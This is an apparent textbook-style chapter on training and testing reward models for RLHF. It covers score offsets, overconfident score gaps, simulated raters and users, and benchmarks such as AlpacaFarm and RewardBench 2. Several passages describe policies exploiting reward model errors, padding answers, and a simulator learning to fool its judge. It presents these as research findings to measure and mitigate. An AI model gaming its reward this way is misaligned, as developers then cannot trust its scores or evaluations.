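The constant $c(x)$ can differ for every prompt. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 fit a rater's choice exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4. A poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a cover letter that scores 1, because no rater compared them and the offset between the two prompts is arbitrary.

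In theory these offsets don't harm the policy, because the rescaling in the formula for the best policy removes any constant. Some training algorithms also remove them by subtracting the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The offsets cause problems when someone compares raw scores across prompts, for instance by keeping only the training examples that score above 2.

Centering the scores only partly helps. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's output so that the responses their contractors had written scored 0 on average. This keeps the scores in a convenient range, but it shifts every score by the same amount, so the offsets between prompts remain. Subtracting a running mean has the same limitation.

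The comparisons don't limit the size of the gaps either. Most pairs get a single judgment, so the observed share for the chosen response is 100%, which only an infinite gap could match. If the network can rank every training pair correctly (statisticians call such data separable), it can always lower the loss by widening the gaps, so training pushes them toward infinity. The table shows the effect on a pair for which 73% of people would choose A, but only one person was asked and that person chose A.

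| Score gap | Predicted chance of A | Loss on the one recorded vote | Average loss on new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 1.36 |

The training loss keeps falling while the predictions for new raters get worse. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because any reward gap above zero ranks A first, which matches the choice of 73% of new raters. But the size of the gap affects the policy. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the policy writing A rather than B by 2.7, and a gap of 5 multiplies them by 148.

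### Keeping the gaps finite

The simplest way to limit overfitting is to stop training early. The most common practice is to go through the data only once, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. InstructGPT's developers also had to use all the comparisons from a ranking in the same update, because a response in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons and could otherwise influence up to eight separate updates in one pass. Averaging the losses within each ranking kept long rankings from counting more than short ones. Processing the comparisons together also saved computing power, since the network had to process each response only once.

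Another remedy, label smoothing, treats the recorded choice as less than certain. If the loss gives the preferred response a 90% chance of winning instead of 100%, the best score gap for a single vote is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. A penalty on large scores has a similar effect. Both methods apply equally to every pair, including those that nobody would dispute. Telling a contested pair from an obvious one requires either more votes on that pair or a network that has learned from similar pairs.

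### Separate scores for separate qualities

A common objection to reward models is that one number cannot represent many qualities. Zhao gives the example of a rater comparing two answers to a medical question. The rater prefers the more cautious answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat, but the choice doesn't show how much caution or brevity counted. With enough comparisons of answers that mix the two differently, a single score can reflect an average trade-off. But that trade-off is built into the network, where developers can't easily inspect or change it.

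A multi-score model scores each response separately on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Suppose response A scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, while B scores 1 and 2. With equal weights, B has the higher average, 1.5 to 1. If helpfulness counts for 80%, A has the higher average, 2.2 to 1.2. Developers can change these weights without retraining the reward model, or reject any response whose safety score is below 0, however helpful it is. But they usually need raters to judge each quality separately. Policy training still needs a single reward for each response, so someone has to choose the weights or another rule for combining the scores.

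Reward models that combine several separate scores don't necessarily rank responses more accurately than those that give a single score. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) tested several reward models on the RM-Bench benchmark. ArmoRM, which combines several scores, averaged 67.7%, while an ordinary single-score model averaged 70.2%. The two models also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against using several scores.

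Another approach splits the score into components without asking raters to label them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a model that adds up many learned components, few of which are active at once. On a hard part of RM-Bench, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model. The weaker correlation is an improvement if raters' preference for longer answers was misleading the model, though some longer answers are better.

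Hong and colleagues' reward model receives some example comparisons along with the response and scores it by the standard those examples suggest, so the standard can vary. Its accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about level with the ordinary model's 70.2%, so its advantage is flexibility rather than accuracy. The examples can also set a bad standard. When they favored harmful or dishonest responses, the model followed them up to 89% of the time.

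### Scores with a stated uncertainty

When an ordinary reward model predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer one response to another, people may be evenly split, or the model may have learned nothing useful about such responses. More data would resolve only the second case. Siththaranjan's group used a predicted spread of opinion, which represents disagreement among people. Hong and colleagues designed their model to represent both this disagreement and how much evidence the model has.

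It gives each response a score $u$ and a confidence value $s$. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the scores yields a predicted share $\mu = \sigma(u^+ - u^-)$. The two confidence values combine into a concentration $\tau$, and together they define a probability distribution over the true share of people who prefer the first response:

$$\text{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,\ (1-\mu)\tau\big)$$

With $\mu = 0.73$ and $\tau = 4$, this is 73% give or take 20 percentage points (one standard deviation). With $\tau = 100$, it is 73% give or take 4 percentage points.

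The loss includes a KL penalty that pulls this distribution toward a uniform one, in which every share is equally likely. Hong and colleagues prove that the best fit is then always finite. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best prediction for a recorded choice is 92%, a gap of 2.4. As with label smoothing, this cap is the same for every pair, so the penalty keeps gaps from growing without limit but can't by itself identify the contested pairs.

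The penalty also accounted for most of the measured benefit. The researchers reversed a fraction of the example comparisons and checked whether the model reversed the same fraction of its new judgments. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model that also received the examples, 0.25 for the new model without the penalty, 0.14 with a fixed penalty, and 0.10 with a penalty that weakened as examples were added. The test measures how proportionately the model follows its examples, but not whether people choose A 73% of the time when the model predicts 73%.

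To use the confidence in policy training, Hong and colleagues multiplied each response's score by its confidence and used the product as the reward for training a small model on math. The trained model solved 53.8% of the problems on a standard test, against 51.4% with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% with a program that checked the final answers. But the reward model had also received eight examples of correct and incorrect reasoning, so the confidence may not explain the gain. Multiplying by confidence also means that the scores' arbitrary offset can change which response gets the higher reward. If two responses score 1.2 and 0.4 with confidences of 1 and 2, the first gets the higher reward, 1.2 to 0.8. Adding 1 to both scores would fit the comparisons equally well, but the second would then get the higher reward, 2.8 to 2.2.

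Developers can also estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and checking where their scores differ, mainly to keep the policy from exploiting reward model errors during training. These estimates don't catch mistakes that all the raters share. If raters consistently prefer confident wrong answers, collecting more of their comparisons will only make the reward models more certain that those answers are better.

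### Models that write a critique first

An ordinary reward model produces its score in one pass through the network, which is a poor way to check a long calculation. A generative reward model, such as the one NVIDIA uses in its Nemotron-Cascade 2 project, writes an analysis before giving a verdict or score. But generative models tended to score lower than ordinary ones on reward model tests, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

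Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, traced much of the problem with generative preference models to how they are trained. Developers often use reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the model's verdict matches the rater's and 0 when it doesn't. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way to compare two responses correctly predicted 64.7% of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness but only 53.7% on math, where guessing would get 50%.

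Their alternative, BTPO, goes back to the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model writes a critique of each response separately and then answers whether the response is good. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of "Yes" for the two responses, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is

$$\frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\ln p$ as the score. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a prediction of 67%. Because the critiques vary from one attempt to the next, training samples four per response and averages over them. The gradient again contains the probability of the choice the rater did not make, so misranked pairs count more. Rewarding matching verdicts leaves out this weight. The researchers removed it to see how much it mattered, using a 3-billion-parameter model:

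| Training method | Accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness | Accuracy on math |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary reward model given prewritten critiques | 69.1% | 78.1% |
| BTPO without the weight | 59.1% | 62.1% |
| BTPO | 70.5% | 81.6% |

The weight made a large difference, but prewritten critiques added almost nothing. BTPO's advantage over the ordinary model was largest in math, where a program can often check the answer without a reward model. On helpfulness and harmlessness, where developers need a reward model more, the advantage was 1.3 points on 1,000 test pairs. That could be chance for this one model, although BTPO also came out ahead on the other models tested. The critiques also take a lot of compute, since they could run to 1,000 tokens each and scoring a million responses could mean generating a billion tokens.

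A critique can cover accuracy, tone and safety separately, unlike a single number, but it still ends in one verdict, and the reasons it gives may be bad. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution. Its critique called both factually correct and praised the better one's structure, but a human critic had found historical errors in the other. When the researchers compared models' critiques with human ones, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. These figures may be somewhat high, since a critique can differ from the human's and still be valid. In math, correct answers rarely came from invalid reasoning, because a wrong method seldom produces the right number, whereas a guess between two verdicts is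 right half the time.

Wang and colleagues gave the reward model a bonus when its verdict was correct and its critique shared enough of the human critic's main points. Both models they tested predicted raters' choices better with the bonus. Comparing critiques with a human's was more accurate than the simpler method of having another language model judge them directly. On 49 hand-checked critiques, GPT-5-mini was right 86% of the time with the human critique and 49% without it. Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus for examples that lacked one. A reward model trained on these predictions can exploit the predictor's errors, just as a policy can exploit a reward model's.

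## Starting from simulated feedback

Developers can also replace human raters with simulated ones, which are programs or models that pick the better of two responses at a fraction of the cost. Researchers use simulated raters to try out training methods before paying for human judgments. Developers use them to produce a first set of training labels for people to correct. They also use simulated users to continue a conversation with the policy. A simulator that does one of these jobs well may be a poor choice for another.

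### A scripted rater compared with people

The simplest simulated rater compares options by their true reward. For tasks where that reward was known, Christiano and colleagues wrote a program, which they called an oracle, that always chose the video clip with the higher reward and marked clips with equal reward as tied. In other runs, human contractors supplied the comparisons.

On the robotics tasks, human comparisons were at least half as efficient as the oracle's and sometimes equally efficient. On most Atari games, human feedback worked about as well as the oracle's or slightly worse, and the results were often similar to those from 40% fewer oracle comparisons. The researchers suspected that the shortfall came from labeling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that bunched the comparisons in a narrow range of game situations.

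Human feedback worked better than the oracle's on two tasks. In one, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk. The researchers had asked contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this guidance proved useful. The other was the driving game Enduro, where a beginner rarely passes another car by chance, so the true reward offers little to learn from at first. People tended to reward any progress toward passing. An oracle is therefore not an upper limit on what human feedback can achieve. But each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle's results average three to five, so only large differences are meaningful.

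An oracle also helps narrow down the cause of a failure. The Pong policy that endlessly repeated the same volley had learned from an oracle's comparisons, so rater error cannot explain its behavior.

### Raters designed to make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around simulated raters with known flaws. Their basic rater compares two clips, A and B, of $H$ steps each, using the true reward $r_t$ at each step:

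$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\!\left(\eta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\,\big(r_t^A - r_t^B\big)\right)$$

A larger $\eta$ makes the choices more consistent. A $\gamma$ below 1 gives less weight to the early part of a clip, as a person who mostly remembers the ending might. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a moment ten steps before the end counts 35% as much as the last one. The researchers tested one flaw at a time:

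| Simulated rater | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Noisy | Chooses by the formula with $\eta = 1$, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is |
| Short-sighted | Judges mainly by the end of the clip ($\gamma = 0.9$) |
| Skipping | Discards the pair if neither clip earns enough |
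| Indifferent | Declares a tie if the totals are close |

Two training methods did fairly well on four simulated robot tasks when the labels were correct, but they often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken raters. Label smoothing didn't help. On a difficult walking task, the skipping and indifferent raters produced better policies than the perfect one, perhaps because the perfect rater had to name a winner even when the clips were nearly equal. This suggests letting human raters say they can't decide.

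The noisy and mistaken raters represent different theories of human error. Christiano and colleagues had assumed something close to the mistaken rater. They supposed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so their model never predicted a choice with more than 95% confidence. Developers can find out which theory fits their raters by having several people judge some obvious pairs. Lee and colleagues accept that none of their simulated raters may match a real person exactly, but later work, including *RIME* (2024), a training method designed for noisy labels, has adopted them as a standard test.

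In at least one case, researchers checked predictions from a noisy simulated rater against results from people. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, designed a rating interface that splits long responses into single claims and links similar ones. They first had a language model score 50 pairs, with and without the splitting, and turned the scores into choices at different levels of consistency. Splitting helped most reliably when the simulated rater was inconsistent. When 160 people then tried the interface, their agreement with an existing dataset's labels rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, with a larger gain of 6.4 points among those who were less certain. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect and who would benefit, but it couldn't predict that people would take 18 seconds longer per comparison.

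### A reward model in place of human preference

Language tasks have no true reward to look up, so researchers often make one. They train a large reward model on human comparisons, freeze it, and treat its scores as the truth for the rest of the experiment. This "gold" reward model labels pairs of responses, a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and a policy trains against the proxy. The gold model then grades the policy's responses. Because it can grade every response at every stage, researchers can see exactly where the proxy score diverges from the gold score. Leo Gao and colleagues used this design to measure overoptimization, and Google DeepMind used a feedback simulator in an experiment on collecting feedback during training.

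The gold model's scores are only assumed to be correct. If the gold model overrates long answers and the smaller model learns to do the same, a policy that pads its answers will score higher on both, and the padding will look like real improvement. Such experiments can therefore reveal only the errors that the smaller model doesn't share with the gold model.

### AlpacaFarm's pool of judges

Another way to simulate raters is to prompt a language model to pick the better response. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether researchers could develop training methods with this simulated feedback and then apply what they learned to human feedback.

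The researchers created 13 simulated raters by writing different prompts for three OpenAI models, GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003. The prompts varied in format and in their example judgments, and two of the GPT-4 raters had instructions to prefer long or short responses. One rater from the pool judged each pair of responses, shown in random order because the models tended to favor whichever came first. To produce training labels, they also reversed a quarter of the judgments at random. A thousand of these labels cost $6, compared with $300 for human ones.

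Before the random reversals, the pool of simulated raters agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another human rater did (66%). Their style preferences were also similar to people's. When two responses differed in length, the simulated raters chose the longer one 64% of the time and people chose it 62% of the time. For responses containing lists, the figures were 63% and 69%.

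A single GPT-4 prompt had even higher agreement, at 68%, but it was too consistent. One judgment differed from the majority of several others by the same kind of rater 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt. This difference affected training. With labels from people or the noisy pool, responses improved at first and then got worse as the policy was pushed toward higher scores. With labels from the single prompt, they kept improving, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that overoptimization wasn't a problem.

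Further tests showed that the random reversals caused most of this effect, and the variety of raters much less. But the researchers had tried reversal rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest at which overoptimization appeared. The simulator therefore agrees with people on this point partly because of how they tuned it. This agreement supports the idea that noisy labels contribute to overoptimization, but it is weak evidence that the simulator would predict effects it wasn't tuned to show.

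### Whether the best method stays the best

The main test was whether methods ranked the same way in simulation and with people. The researchers trained models on simulated labels and had simulated raters evaluate them, then repeated both steps with people. The methods included proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, and expert iteration, which generates many responses, keeps the ones the reward model scores highest, and trains the policy to imitate them. The table shows how often raters preferred each model's responses to Davinci003's.

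| Model | Simulated labels and raters | Human labels and raters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 responses | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating the preferred response in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Starting model, no comparisons | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Across eleven systems, the rank correlation between simulated and human results was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. That figure includes systems the researchers only evaluated, such as GPT-4, which differ so much in quality that almost any rater would order them correctly. For the six models the researchers trained, the correlation was 0.94. Only four of those six had learned from comparisons, and simulated and human feedback ranked these four in the same order. Four methods would match by chance one time in 24, so this is good evidence from a small sample.

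The percentages differed between human and simulated raters. People rated PPO 8 points higher than the simulated raters did, and GPT-4 about 9 points lower. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated raters favored responses from the model doing the rating, which may explain the difference for GPT-4.

People also judged policies trained on simulated labels. The starting model won 44% of its comparisons with Davinci003. Training on human labels raised this to 55%, and training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt raised it to 50%. With labels from the noisy pool, the win rate was 43%, no better than the starting model's. The single prompt was therefore better for training a model that people would use, even though the noisy pool was better for predicting how methods would perform with people.

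### Simulated labels as a first draft

Anyone who plans to train on simulated labels should therefore leave out the deliberate noise. Reversing a quarter of the labels turns a preference held by 90% of raters into one that appears in 70% of the labels. The lead over an even split shrinks from 40 points to 20, and measuring it with the same relative precision takes about four times as many labels. More labels can make up for random errors but not for consistent ones, so developers who start from simulated labels usually want people to correct them.

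Training on a language model's judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a well-known early version, a model compares responses against written principles. Developers can also use existing data, such as readers' votes on a question-and-answer forum. They can treat the answer with more votes as the preferred one when two answers address the same question, and pretrain a reward model on millions of such pairs. Votes also depend on when an answer appeared and who wrote it, so later human comparisons have to correct for these biases. In robotics, a developer can pretrain a reward model on scripted raters' choices across many simulated tasks, then adapt it to a new task with a few human comparisons. This works best when the new task resembles the old ones, because pretraining teaches the network which features of movement tend to matter.

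Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a much larger attempt to combine the two kinds of label in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of the comparisons, a language model had written the prompt, the responses or both. They kept 26 million after checking them in two stages.

The first stage went through eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. In each round:

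1. People checked some pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run to test it. They could consult language models but had to make the final judgment themselves.
2. Language models labeled other pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels. The researchers tested it on the human-checked pairs.
3. Where the reward model was wrong or unsure, the researchers looked for similar unchecked pairs. A wrong prediction led to as many as eight new pairs, while a correct prediction made with 90% confidence led to one.
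4. Language models labeled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

People took no part in the second stage. A pair could stay if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label, and language models rejudged many of the others. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on human-checked labels alone and used it as a second filter. They call this a gold reward model, but they used it to select training data, whereas overoptimization experiments use a gold model to define what counts as good.

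The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven test sets, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. The amount of data alone does not explain the difference, because adding 12 million unchecked pairs in an earlier version of the project did not improve on the initial reward model.

To find out what did help, the researchers compared ways of checking the data in the first round. Checking by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, and human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved without examples. A separate experiment compared three ways for people to do the checking:

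| What the human checkers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No checking (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

People who only read two responses and chose one improved the data very little. The gain was 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference that the choice of data subset could make. Most of the benefit came from the tools and the guidance, which a language model had written. These results therefore support careful checking, with a person responsible for the verdict, more than human opinion as such.

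The automatic stage could also preserve errors, because it favors labels that the current reward models agree with. One result suggests that most of the labels it removed were wrong. When the researchers swapped the winner and loser in each of the 14 million discarded pairs and trained on those as well, the average score rose from 85.8% to 88.6%. But they did not check those pairs by hand, and the scores measure agreement with test sets, which may share the same biases.

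Liu and colleagues report that fully automatic checking gave unsatisfactory results. They could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models of 2025 at that scale, so newer judges may do better.

### Simulated users who keep talking

A comparison of two responses doesn't show how the conversation would continue. To train or test a policy on whole conversations, developers also need the user's messages. They usually have a language model write these, and often have it rate the conversation afterward.

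Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, in which an AI agent changes flights or handles returns. The simulators and people played the customer, while the agent and tasks stayed the same.

They measured how closely each simulator resembled people in its style, the information it gave, its requests for clarification and its reactions to errors. They scored each behavior by taking the simulator's rate and people's rate, then dividing the smaller by the average of the two. If 1% of a simulator's messages are short and 29% of people's are, the score is 1/15, or about 7 out of 100. The table shows the scores for four of GPT-4o's behaviors.

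| Share of messages that | GPT-4o | People | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are short | 1.0% | 29.0% | 7 |
| Are polite | 49.0% | 15.3% | 48 |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | 67 |
| Switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | 61 |

An overall index averages the four kinds of behavior with two other measures: how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matched its success rate with people, and how closely the simulator's ratings matched people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

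Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. A real customer might start with just a first name and a vague request, then complain if the agent got it wrong. The simulators' cooperation made the agent look better than it was. It completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. A policy trained only with simulated customers like these gets little practice at asking for missing information or calming someone down.

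The simulators also rated the quality of the conversation too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the overall experience by 18%. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so subtracting the same amount from all its ratings wouldn't fix the problem.

The people in the study were also role-playing, with no flight to change and no money at stake, so the gap between simulators and real customers could be larger than measured. It could also be smaller in other settings, such as coding, where the researchers collected no data.

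Prompting did not easily fix the behavior. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some behaviors moved closer to people's, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Training may work better, but it brings back the problem of exploitable scores. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator to write messages that a language-model judge could not tell from a real user's. The judge compared a simulated message with a real one and gave a score from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that the simulated one was more likely to be real. In early runs, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge found more convincing than real ones, so the researchers stopped rewarding anything above 5. In a test with 360 people, participants still picked the simulated chat message over the real one 57% of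 the time. The simulator did better than the others tested, but a perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so its messages may exaggerate the traits people associate with human writers.

### Moving from simulated to real feedback

These findings suggest a way to use simulation without depending on it. Developers should first collect a small set of human comparisons of responses from the current policy, with several people judging at least some of the pairs. They should then divide the set by prompt, using one part to adjust the simulator and the other to test it. If they used the same judgments for both, they couldn't tell whether the simulator had learned to predict people in general or only those judgments. Zhou and colleagues give similar advice for simulated users, and recommend using different people and tasks for the test.

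The human set need not be large. If a simulator agrees with people on a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when $p$ is 50%, at 4.9 percentage points for 400 comparisons. At AlpacaFarm's prices, 400 comparisons would cost about $120. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. They have to be independent, so 400 pairs from a few long rankings would be less informative. The overall figure can also be good even if one area is weak. If the 400 pairs cover ten topics equally, each topic has 40 pairs and a margin of about 15 points.

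Besides checking how often the simulator agrees with people, developers should compare how often each prefers longer answers, lists, or whichever response comes first. If the simulator is for developing methods, its noise should also match people's, both in amount and in which comparisons it affects. AlpacaFarm reversed obvious and close judgments at the same rate, while people probably disagree more about close ones.

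Developers can then choose a training method in simulation, but they have to retune its settings on human labels. For PPO, Dubois and colleagues settled on a KL penalty of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. The random reversal of 25% of the simulated labels may partly explain the difference. Even if every simulated rater prefers the same response, only 75% of the labels will show it, so the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is never more than 1.1. When the gaps are smaller, the penalty has to be weaker for the reward to have the same effect on the policy.

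The remaining human effort should go to pairs where the simulator and people disagree, as in the first stage of Skywork-Reward-V2. These pairs are useful for training but harder than average, so accuracy on them doesn't reflect the reward model's overall accuracy, which can be measured on the comparisons set aside at the start.

### When the simulator and the policy share a blind spot

The main objection to simulated feedback is that the rater may miss the policy's errors, because both are usually language models trained on much of the same text. If neither recognizes made-up citations, the rater will reward them, the policy will write more of them, and a simulated evaluation will show an improvement.

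AlpacaFarm contains a clear example of a false improvement, whatever its cause. Training with PPO on the noisy simulated labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% when the simulated raters that had supplied the labels also graded the result. When people graded it, the win rate went from 44% to 43%. Using another company's model as the judge might reduce the bias a model has toward its own responses, but not the errors that language models have in common. Most of the simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested were too easy on the agent, whichever company had built them.

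The rankings that carried over from simulation to people are consistent with this. A simulator can rank methods correctly if it misjudges them all in roughly the same way. AlpacaFarm also retrained each method on human labels before people judged it, which kept the simulator's errors out of the final models. A ranking can still go wrong if one method exploits the simulator's errors more than another does. With the single GPT-4 prompt, choosing the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than PPO, but people found the opposite.

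The evidence supports using simulation to choose between methods and using simulated labels as a first draft, but a claim that people prefer the finished model requires human judgments. Even the evidence about choosing methods is narrow, because it comes from a 7-billion-parameter policy answering simple, single-turn requests, with much stronger models as the raters. A developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use as a rater.

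## Testing a reward model before using it

Testing a reward model costs much less than a failed training run. Developers can first test the model on comparisons they already have, then check the size of its score gaps, run public benchmarks, and finally look for specific weaknesses.

### Accuracy on unseen comparisons

The basic test is to set aside some human comparisons, train the reward model on the rest, and count how often it scores the rater's choice higher in the comparisons set aside. Developers should divide the comparisons by prompt so that no response appears in both parts.

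Because raters disagree, even a perfect reward model would fall short of 100%. On a pair where a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular response, the best possible accuracy against a single rater is $p$, and two raters agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which limits how accurately a reward model could predict their choices. The highest possible accuracy was 84% if every pair was equally contested, and 72.6% if the contractors were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Any other pattern gives a limit between these two. The reward model was 69.6% accurate on contractors it hadn't learned from, so it was between 3 and 14 points below the best possible result.

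Narrowing that range takes several raters per test pair. Developers can then look separately at the pairs on which raters agreed, where a wrong answer is probably the model's fault. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of software that grades the severity of cyberbullying, gives some idea of how much disputed items matter. The software's error rate was 1.91 times as high on comments where fewer than four of five annotators chose the same grade.

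The ceiling also helps explain why one reward model can score very differently on different tests. An 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained scored 93.7% on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark with hand-checked answers, but 70.6% on PPE Preference, which consists of real people's votes.

### Calibration

Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the gap between two responses' scores, so developers also check calibration. When a calibrated reward model gives one response in a pair a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer that response 70% of the time.

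To check calibration, developers take the response the model scores higher in each pair, group the pairs by its predicted chance of winning, and count how often it won. Here is an invented example:

| Average prediction | Share of test pairs | Raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 58% |
| 80% | 40% | 70% |
| 95% | 20% | 80% |

The expected calibration error is the average difference between prediction and result, weighted by the number of pairs:

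$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 15 = 7.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) warns against testing a reward model's calibration on the probability it gives to the response the rater chose. That response always won, so every prediction below 100% would look too low.

A low calibration error doesn't make a reward model good. The model in the table is right 67% of the time, so if it gave every prediction 67% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but developers couldn't use those confidence levels to identify close pairs. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes this weakness. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that adding wrong labels to the training data reduced calibration error, perhaps because noise keeps the score gaps small.

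Developers can correct a reward model's overconfidence without retraining it. *WildReward* (2026), a project that trained reward models on users' conversations with chatbots, used half of a test set to fit a formula that converts score gaps into probabilities. On the other half, those probabilities were off by less than 3 percentage points on average. But the test measured how often the model picked the benchmark's correct answer, which may differ from how often people would pick that answer.

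If a reward model exaggerates all the score gaps between responses by the same factor, a stronger KL penalty can offset the error. Uneven overconfidence is harder to fix because it makes the policy favor some qualities too much, so it helps to check calibration separately for each type of prompt and each source of responses. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates implied by a reward model's scores with the win rates from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The reward model scored some chatbots' answers too highly. A correction based on two chatbots improved its agreement with people on other chatbots as well.

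Models that write out their judgments also need to be checked for whether their verdicts match their scores. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) tested eight language models as judges and found calibration errors of 6 points or less for seven of them. But in 11.6% of the comparisons with a clear verdict, the judge chose the response to which it had given the lower score.

### RewardBench 2

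Public benchmarks let developers compare their reward model with others, but the scores eventually stop being informative. Liu and colleagues found that as scores on the original RewardBench rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on seven newer tests did not consistently improve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with those models.

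*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so reward models are less likely to have seen them in training. In five of the six categories, the reward model must score the one correct response above three wrong ones, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. The table includes scores for the best model in the paper, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model prompted to judge responses.

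| Category | What makes a response wrong | Skywork | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False statements, identified by two language models | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | Breaks a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | Wrong final answer, checked by hand | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Complies or refuses when it shouldn't | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Answers a slightly altered question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
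| Ties | Incorrect, when several answers are correct | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The ties category includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A good reward model scores every correct color above every wrong answer, with a larger gap between correct and wrong answers than among the correct ones. If it scored "red" far above the other correct colors, it would push a policy toward always saying "red."

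Much stronger language models have appeared since these results, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, a database entry with results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model will be. For best-of-n, they generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks and had 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

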